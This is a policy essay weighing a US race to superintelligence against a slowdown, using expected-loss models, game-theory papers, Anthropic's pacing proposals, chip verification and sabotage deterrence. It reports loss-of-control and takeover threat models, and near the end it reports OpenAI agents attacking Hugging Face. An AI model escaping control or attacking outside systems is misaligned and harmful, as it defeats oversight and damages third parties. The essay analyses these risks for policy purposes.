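The answer depends most on how much a slowdown would improve safety and how much it would shrink the American lead. If slowing raised the chance of a Chinese lead only to 20%, racing wouldn't be worth it unless Chinese dominance were worse than extinction. People who argue about the Chinese Communist Party's character are arguing about how bad Chinese dominance would be, but they can agree completely on that and still disagree about whether to race.

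American dominance matters less in this example because it is the most likely outcome whether the United States races or slows down. The country ends up controlling a superintelligence 72% of the time if it races and 54% if it slows down, so a bad American government makes both strategies worse.

The choice also depends on the overall risk of losing control, even if slowing always lowers that risk by ten percentage points. If the risk were 60% when racing and 50% when slowing, d would have to exceed about 0.63 for racing to be the better choice. At 90% and 80%, slowing would be better even if Chinese dominance were as bad as extinction, because control would so probably be lost that no country would be likely to dominate.

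Nobody has measured how much a slowdown would help China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the American lead in computing power as growing, which is a reason to expect a small effect. But it distinguishes between computing power, models, and the applications of those models, which might one day include manufacturing and weapons. The United States could stay ahead in computing power and models and still fall behind in applications. Someone who expects applications to decide the contest should put the chance of a Chinese lead higher with or without a slowdown, and it isn't obvious that a pause in training new models would raise that chance much further.

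### A simulation that favoured racing

In July 2024, a pseudonymous forum contributor, frustrated that people arguing about the race never stated their numbers, tried a more elaborate calculation. The contributor ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain quantity at random many thousands of times and averages the results. The contributor had expected it to show that racing was a mistake, but racing came out slightly ahead.

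The simulation compared four outcomes, with extinction worth 0 and a future led by a careful international consortium worth 1:

| Who builds transformative AI | Average chance of existential catastrophe | Average value otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, after the United States drops out | 15% | 0.85 |
| An international consortium | 2% | 1.00 |

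China started about a year behind the United States. It took four years longer if the United States dropped out, and the consortium took about 20 years longer than an American project in a race.

Racing had an average value of 0.754, and dropping out had one of 0.722. The writer then supposed that the United States dropped out and tried to persuade China to join the consortium. This was worth 0.748 with a 10% chance of success and 0.774 with a 20% chance. The writer concluded that a 20% chance would justify the attempt, but the attempt breaks even with racing at about 13%.

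Racing won in the simulation because the alternative was to concede the race to China completely, not because the writer assumed that Chinese rule would be terrible. The simulation sets d at about 0.2 and u at 0.05 after a race. With those values and the invented probabilities above, the formula gives a loss of 0.20 for slowing and 0.25 for racing, so slowing would be better. Several commenters objected that few supporters of a pause want to concede the race. Many would pause while the United States found out whether China would cooperate, and resume if it wouldn't.

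Other objections concerned the numbers. The simulation drew the American and Chinese completion dates separately, from ranges spanning decades, so a one-year lead had little effect on who won. Its averages imply that the United States won only about 53% of the races. A commenter proposed setting the Chinese date one year after the American one, give or take about a year. The United States would then win about 84% of the time, the value of racing would be about 0.82, and the consortium plan would need a 38% chance of success. The writer later linked the two dates and reported no perceptible change, which is surprising given these figures.

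That correction favours racing, but another objection favours restraint. The main reason to fear a race is that competitors will put less effort into safety, and the writer assumed that this effort makes little difference, with dropping out lowering China's risk by only five percentage points. If the American risk in a race were 17% instead of 10%, and nothing else changed, the original result would reverse. A footnote gives the writer's own estimate of that risk as about 55%, though anyone who thinks so should presumably raise the other risks too.

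The simulation also left out bargaining. A supporter of an international project pointed out that the United States could keep competing while it negotiated, and that China would have less reason to negotiate if it knew the United States would stop regardless. Others debated whether two rivals could cooperate over many rounds. If both know which round is the last, each has a reason to cheat in that round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Cooperation can survive if neither knows when the contest will end. The writer agreed that these considerations mattered but didn't know how to quantify them.

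Ranking the outcomes can't settle this choice. Two people could agree that extinction is worse than Chinese dominance, and Chinese dominance worse than American dominance, but still disagree about whether to accept ten more percentage points of extinction risk to reduce the risk of Chinese dominance by thirty. One reader thought the writer's many guesses gave false precision and that a ranking would have been enough.

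### The argument against racing, premise by premise

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, conclude that racing isn't in any country's interest. They ask what would serve a country's own security, leaving aside what would be best for the world, and say that the case for racing usually rests on four premises:

1. It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
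3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is racing to AGI or is likely to.

At first they accept all four and argue that racing would still be more dangerous than its supporters admit. They list five ways AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm: takeover by a misaligned AI, someone using an obedient AI to dominate the world, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a chain of failures that ends in social collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems.

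Preventing misalignment would remove only the first of these. Obedient AI might help with the others, but addressing them also requires laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time. The total risk can be worrying even if each of the five is unlikely. If each independently had a hypothetical 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23%.

Supporters of racing reasonably reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study and may need AI to help with the research, so slowing AI development would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that speed still matters. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it.

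They also use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer can safely build AI up to a certain level of ability and safety research raises that level. The danger begins when the developer's best system exceeds it. Tests can show that the limit is close, but that helps only if the developer is able to stop. A race makes much existing safety research less useful, including tests for dangerous abilities, because a company that has decided to go ahead anyway gains little from a warning.

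The second premise is weaker than it looks, because an AI that could easily defeat opponents with today's systems might not defeat opponents whose systems were almost as good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine that a country might need AI at level 30 to defeat a rival still at level 15. Rivals could prevent such a gap by stealing the leader's models, and AI companies are far from able to keep out the most capable state hackers. An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could open the gap quickly, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI. If that happened, no country would hold the advantage.

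This premise can change whether a state should pause. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two equal states in a winner-takes-all race should pause together once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 0.8, and alone once it exceeds 2.2. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, those thresholds fall to about 0.2 and 1.2.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the third premise for the sake of argument but add that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. They leave this possible difference out of their payoffs, and including it would strengthen their case.

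They reject the fourth premise. In 2025, they pointed out that governments were investing little in frontier systems, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that many of the best models were open-weight. None of this would be likely in an all-out race. The point about open-weight models is weaker now that some Chinese companies keep their best models private, but there is still no public evidence of a Chinese state programme to build superintelligence.

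They sum up the argument by adjusting the payoffs in a game between two countries. Each row includes the changes made in the rows above it:

| | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

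The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas, so the danger of a race doesn't by itself give either country enough reason to stop. In the third, a country whose rival holds back does equally well by racing or holding back. Only the last change makes it an assurance game, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that cooperation would bring large benefits. With the final payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the payoffs to show the order of the outcomes, so the exact figures are only illustrative.

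The analysis could have raised the payoff for a country that holds back alone, which stays at 0 even if AI doesn't give the winner a decisive advantage. In that case, the country shouldn't lose everything. If its payoff were more than 1, holding back would be the better choice whatever its rival did.

They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think this case is unrealistic, partly because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. That is reasonable, but they haven't answered someone who is convinced that China will race anyway.

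### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and governments know this, a country would have to avoid war, loss of control, and the concentration of power at home in order to win.

A rival that feared losing its nuclear deterrent could attack the leader's data centres, or it could steal the leader's work, as the Soviet Union stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. Keeping spies out would help protect the leader's lead, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack. The leader could avoid this dilemma if its rivals didn't understand the implications of superintelligence, but then it wouldn't need to race them. It could also try to hide the project, but that would be very hard with so many data centres. Its rivals might also hold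 off from attacking because they thought they could win the race, but that implies a close race with no time to spare for safety.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would require the same fast improvement that makes AI difficult to control, because rivals could see a slower advance coming and copy it or interfere. A system able to overpower every army and every other advanced AI would also do the most damage if it escaped. And a race would make it harder to prevent an abuse of power at home, because it would encourage the government to work quickly and in secret, with little public oversight.

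Katzke and Futerman deliberately take no position on how likely loss of control is. If controlling a superintelligence were hopeless, a race to build one would be self-defeating. But if control is uncertain, logic alone can't settle whether to race. A decisive advantage for the winner would make racing more dangerous, because it would raise both the chance of losing control and the harm an American winner could do. It would also make holding back more dangerous, because a Chinese victory would be worse. Which danger would grow more is not a question of logic.

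In the paper's own example, the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, and accepts a 10% risk of losing control to avoid a 20% risk of a Chinese superintelligence. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would also refrain. The paper's assurance game requires only an 11% chance of that, because it gives a country that races alone a very low payoff, as if racing usually went badly, whereas in the example racing succeeds nine times out of ten.

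However, the example counts only one of the three barriers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a racing country also had a 90% chance of avoiding war and a 90% chance of remaining a democracy, and that failing at any barrier would be equally ruinous. Its chance of getting past all three would be 73%. Racing would then carry a 27% risk of ruin, compared with 20% for holding back, so the country should hold back. If each chance were 95%, racing would carry a 14% risk and would again be the better choice.

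The example also changes if Chinese dominance isn't as bad as extinction. Let d be the loss from Chinese dominance, where extinction is a loss of 1, and suppose that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. Racing has an expected loss of 0.1 and holding back has an expected loss of 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9d), so racing is better only if d is more than about 0.44. If American dominance would also be a loss, of 0.1, Chinese dominance would have to be almost as bad as extinction (d above about 0.94) for racing to be better.

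American dominance matters much more here than in the first example, where someone was going to build a superintelligence anyway and restraint mostly changed who built it. Here, holding back leaves an 80% chance that nobody builds one. Restraint would therefore probably avoid the risk, created by racing, that the country's own leaders abuse that power.

The self-defeat argument therefore counts against the view that a country should race whatever its rival does, but it doesn't show that a country should always hold back. A government could accept all the assumptions in *The Manhattan Trap* and still sensibly decide to race if it was fairly confident of controlling its AI and fairly sure that China would build its own regardless.

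### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for war. If racing added a 5% chance of a war half as bad as extinction (again, invented numbers), d in the first example would have to exceed about 0.40 instead of 0.36, a small change. But a race might also encourage governments to let machines make nuclear decisions. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent, and think such a system might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, but add that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis and that a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. A slowdown could also raise the risk of war if Washington panicked after China took the lead.

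The formula also assumes that the contest ends when the first superintelligence is created. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own model. If a second country later built its own superintelligence, the world would have to survive both attempts. If the chance of losing control were 20% in the first attempt and 40% in the second, the chance of losing control at least once would be 52%.

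The choice between racing and slowing also leaves out agreements, which could lower the chance of losing control without raising the chance that China leads. If both countries slowed down equally, and the chances of losing control and of a Chinese lead were each 10%, the expected loss would be about 0.15 with d at 0.5 and u at 0, compared with 0.24 for racing and 0.28 for slowing alone. If the United States slowed down first and had to stay slow even if China refused, it would need about a 30% chance of agreement to justify the attempt. If it could return to racing after a refusal, even a small chance of agreement might justify the attempt, as long as its lead didn't shrink much in the meantime.

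Both d and u depend on how long dominance would last. Suppose someone thinks permanent Chinese dominance would destroy 90% of humanity's prospects, but that the regime has only a 30% chance of becoming permanent. If people could recover after it collapsed, d would be about 0.27, which is low enough to favour slowing in the first example. The scale counts only permanent losses, so it leaves out the harm to several generations who might live under the regime before then. American dominance deserves the same discount if it could also end. Extinction doesn't, because nobody would be left to recover from it.

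## What each view implies for policy

How a government weighs loss of control against Chinese dominance should affect what it does. It could speed up to win, build a longer lead and use the extra time to be careful, agree on limits with China, or threaten to sabotage any country that reaches for dominance. Each strategy takes different things for granted:

| Strategy | Losing control of AI | Dominance by a rival | What else has to be true |
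|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | Unlikely, or haste hardly affects it | Very bad, and likely after any slowdown | Whoever is slightly ahead wins |
| Build a lead and use it for caution | A serious danger that extra time would reduce | Very bad | Companies really do slow down once they are ahead |
| Agree on limits | Likely enough to frighten both governments | Bad, but better than extinction | Inspectors can catch cheating |
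| Deter | A serious danger | Bad enough to risk a conflict over | Rivals can see and sabotage each other's projects |

Governments can combine some of these policies. The Trump administration mostly wants to speed up AI development, but it also restricts chip sales to China and has begun talks with Beijing about AI risks.

### Speeding up, and the price of safety rules

On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Trump repeated his September slogan as "Whoever wins SI wins", with "SI" standing for superintelligence (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

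If speeding up AI development had no effect on the chance of losing control, it would be the right choice for anyone who preferred American dominance to Chinese. But people who favour speed often oppose even cheap precautions because they think these would let China take the lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much such rules would shrink America's lead.

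He starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power, then estimates the cost of complying with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy and the rules their models are meant to follow, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, report dangerous results to the government, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expects GPT-6 to cost to train. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would cost more than the tests, so he raises his estimate to 1% of the training cost. He adds perhaps another 1% for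 outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expects campaigners to ask for next.

Alexander treats a tenfold advantage in computing power as worth one to two years. If safety rules cost a company 2% of its budget, it could train with 98% as much computing power, reducing a tenfold advantage to 9.8 times. If every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, that would shorten the lead by three to six days. Even if the rules cost ten times as much as he thinks, they would shorten it by only five to ten weeks.

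His estimate covers testing, reporting and audits, but not a slowdown. He also leaves out a pause, because most people who want one want China to pause too. If one company stopped for six months by itself, the lost time would be like cutting a tenfold advantage in computing power to between threefold and sixfold on Alexander's scale. If China kept going at full speed, the pause would also use up nearly all of the seven months by which Epoch AI thinks American models have led. The fear that China would overtake is therefore a reasonable objection to a long halt by one country, but a poor objection to a law like SB 53.

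Selling chips to China could shrink the American lead far more than these rules would. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed the sales that Nvidia wanted. He points out that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules support those sales. The sales Trump did approve have so far had less effect than projected, because Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips.

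### How Anthropic would build a lead

Anthropic's *2028* paper calls for the United States to lead China by 12 to 24 months. Anthropic wants Washington to crack down on chip smuggling, stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries, and tighten limits on chipmaking tools and their maintenance. It also wants Congress to clarify that distilling American models without permission is illegal, and to help companies share information about who is doing it. The chip restrictions would make distillation harder too, because a laboratory needs many chips to train on millions of another model's answers.

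The lead would then grow partly by itself. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods sooner, and its better models help with the next round of research. In the future the paper argues for, China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

Export controls could make AI safer by delaying when a Chinese laboratory can build a system that might escape or make a dictatorship permanent, and by giving American developers time to be careful before then. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies release models without proper testing and governments are afraid to regulate. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. Amodei has elsewhere listed chip controls among policies that keep options open, but says these policies are not enough.

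The paper is vague about what American companies would do with the extra time. It promises democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, but it also calls for them to adopt AI faster, and it doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

### Amodei's plans for using the lead

Anthropic began to fill that gap in the following months. In June it said it would bring together governments, researchers and rival companies to study whether a coordinated slowdown could work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. In September, Amodei proposed three steps and used the letter's title as the name of his goal.

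The first step is for each leading company to let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law can restrict agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while the United States kept its export controls.

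Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without sacrificing the American lead. Pacing seems unlikely to do both, because a delay of a year or two would use up a lead of 12 to 24 months unless the lead were growing anyway or China slowed down too.

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law to put pacing into effect. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises its five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside every leading company. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. It would also have to meet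 safety thresholds before making its models more capable.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each model with the help of the previous one, and can't start until the wait is over. A 14-day wait would raise the total to only 194 days. If AI later did the same work in 14 days, that wait would double the time, and a 90-day wait would raise it to 104 days. The rule would therefore slow progress most during an intelligence explosion, when people are most likely to lose control. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers and older models could keep working during the wait.

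Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version for itself, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. It has also postponed the main stage of training its next model from November until at least January, and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Amodei said the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

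Among Amodei's critics, Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, thinks slowing down is not enough. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes most of the proposals but says Amodei doesn't explain why he is so sure that Anthropic can build AI safely, or that it would notice in time if it couldn't. Zvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if China and everyone else joined it.

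The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that established companies could afford to comply with the new rules and newcomers couldn't. It adds that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. That payment is a good reason to doubt Accenture's independence. But a speed limit could reduce the danger even if it also helped Anthropic's business, and it would restrict the leading companies first.

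### Has anyone spent a lead on caution?

In 2022, Anthropic had a version of Claude but kept it for safety research. This restraint didn't prevent a commercial race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. Anthropic released Claude in 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, saying it had spent six months making the model safer. Its rivals took about another year to match GPT-4. The delay therefore used up about a third of what turned out to be OpenAI's lead, though some of that time presumably went into improving the product.

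In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners so they could fix their software before others had similar tools. Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as they had averaged per month in 2025.

All these companies delayed a release. That makes misuse less likely, but it does little to prevent a company from losing control of a model on its own computers, where the worst incidents of 2026 began. Anthropic's November delay is more relevant because it postpones training, and the company says no incident prompted it. But the delay is only six weeks so far, and Anthropic alone will decide when it ends.

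Companies have therefore used weeks or months of a lead to be cautious, but never close to two years. They did so voluntarily, and a longer lead over China wouldn't remove the pressure from American rivals. Amodei's answer is regulation that covers every frontier company in the United States, including those that don't want to cooperate. Without it, the plan could leave American companies racing each other with more chips.

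The US government has so far done more to build its lead over China than to use that lead to make AI safer. It tightened its chip rules in November, and Amodei supports three bills in Congress that would tighten export controls further. But the White House Accord, which encourages companies to accept outside evaluators, is voluntary.

### Would the pursuit of a lead provoke a race?

Chinese leaders may see the "overwhelming" American advantage described in Anthropic's paper as the kind of subjugation that Americans fear from China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead increases safety, but the follower's fear of losing can cancel out that gain.

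Alexander considers a version of this worry, that a large American lead would prompt China to make chip independence its first priority instead of roughly its fifth. He finds this argument too clever, because China has long wanted to make its own chips and would keep trying even if it could buy American ones. Trump seems less sure. He said in November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but that if the United States refused, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

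Export controls haven't prevented talks. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue and that his department helped write the chip rule. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage the risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage.

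That is close to what Amodei recommends, and China may accept part of it, since a warning about a runaway system is also useful to the country that is behind. But the more firmly Washington holds its lead, the more any limit will look to Beijing like a way to keep China behind permanently.

### What inspectors could check

An agreement to slow down would have to limit something that outsiders can see. Chips are probably the easiest thing to check, because only a few factories can make the best ones. Inspectors could compare the number of chips that factories ship with the number that data centres declare. Alexander notes that tags reporting where chips are would help to monitor a future pause and would also expose smuggling. Chips that have already been smuggled, or that China makes for itself, would be harder to account for.

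Large data centres are also hard to hide, but a satellite photograph doesn't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a superintelligence.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect forbidden training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and its owner would keep a record of every large training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and rerun small parts of the recorded training to see whether it produced the same fingerprints. They wouldn't need to check many chips. If an owner secretly used 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. However, the method doesn't cover undeclared chips, and it works only if owners can't tamper with the chips.

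Other kinds of cheating would be harder to detect. A developer could spread its training over many small sites or disguise some of it as ordinary use, because much of the later training of modern models consists of letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. And as methods improve, a limit on computing power that was safe one year might be too loose the next.

Amodei's waiting period would be especially hard to check from outside, because it depends on what a company asks its own model to do. A ban on training runs above a certain size would be easier to verify than a promise to improve more slowly.

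Inspectors inside the companies could notice some of what hardware checks miss, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. But according to Zvi, American companies have given these evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. The companies would surely be more reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors, and DeepSeek is unlikely to welcome American ones.

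### The talks between Washington and Beijing

So far the two governments have agreed to talk but have not agreed to limit anything. They held their first AI dialogue in September during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the White House said the next dialogue would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

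Bessent said in a November speech that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Exchanging test methods could help careful developers in both countries without requiring either to slow down. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri would go further. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), he suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

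The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the United States and China had confirmed 27 November as the date of their next dialogue on AI. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be very hard because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just pressed a button. No details of Trump's "joint guardrails" have been published either. He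 and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that trusts neither its own lead nor its rival's promises might turn to threats. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. The prospect of sabotage is meant to deter every state from making such a bid.

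Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are so easy to disrupt. To make deterrence more stable, they suggest that governments state clearly what they would attack and how they would escalate, and that they build large data centres far from cities. Beyond deterrence, they want to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists and to make more chips in the United States.

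Its appeal is that it could restrain both dangers without requiring much trust. A state that can't race to build a superintelligence can't lose control of it or use it to rule the world. Because the arrangement would restrain the United States as well as China, it ought to be more acceptable to Beijing than a permanent American lead.

However, sabotage has to work every time. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, but it might be impossible to punish the owner of a superintelligence. If a rival had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of stopping each attempt to build one, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeded.

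It is also unclear what counts as a bid for dominance. AI improves in small steps, many of which ordinary products also depend on. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A Chinese planner would have to decide whether that justified an attack, or whether to wait until the speedup reached five or ten times, when it might be too late. If Beijing and Washington set different thresholds, one could start a war over something the other considered routine.

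Deterrence is also hard to combine with building a lead. To stay ahead, American companies need to keep Chinese spies and hackers out of their data centres, but the threat of sabotage works only if China can see what is happening inside them and interfere.

An accident could also look like sabotage. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have thought Washington was trying to shut down China's data centres. The new incident channel could help, but Washington can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI took about a week to work out that the agents were its own.
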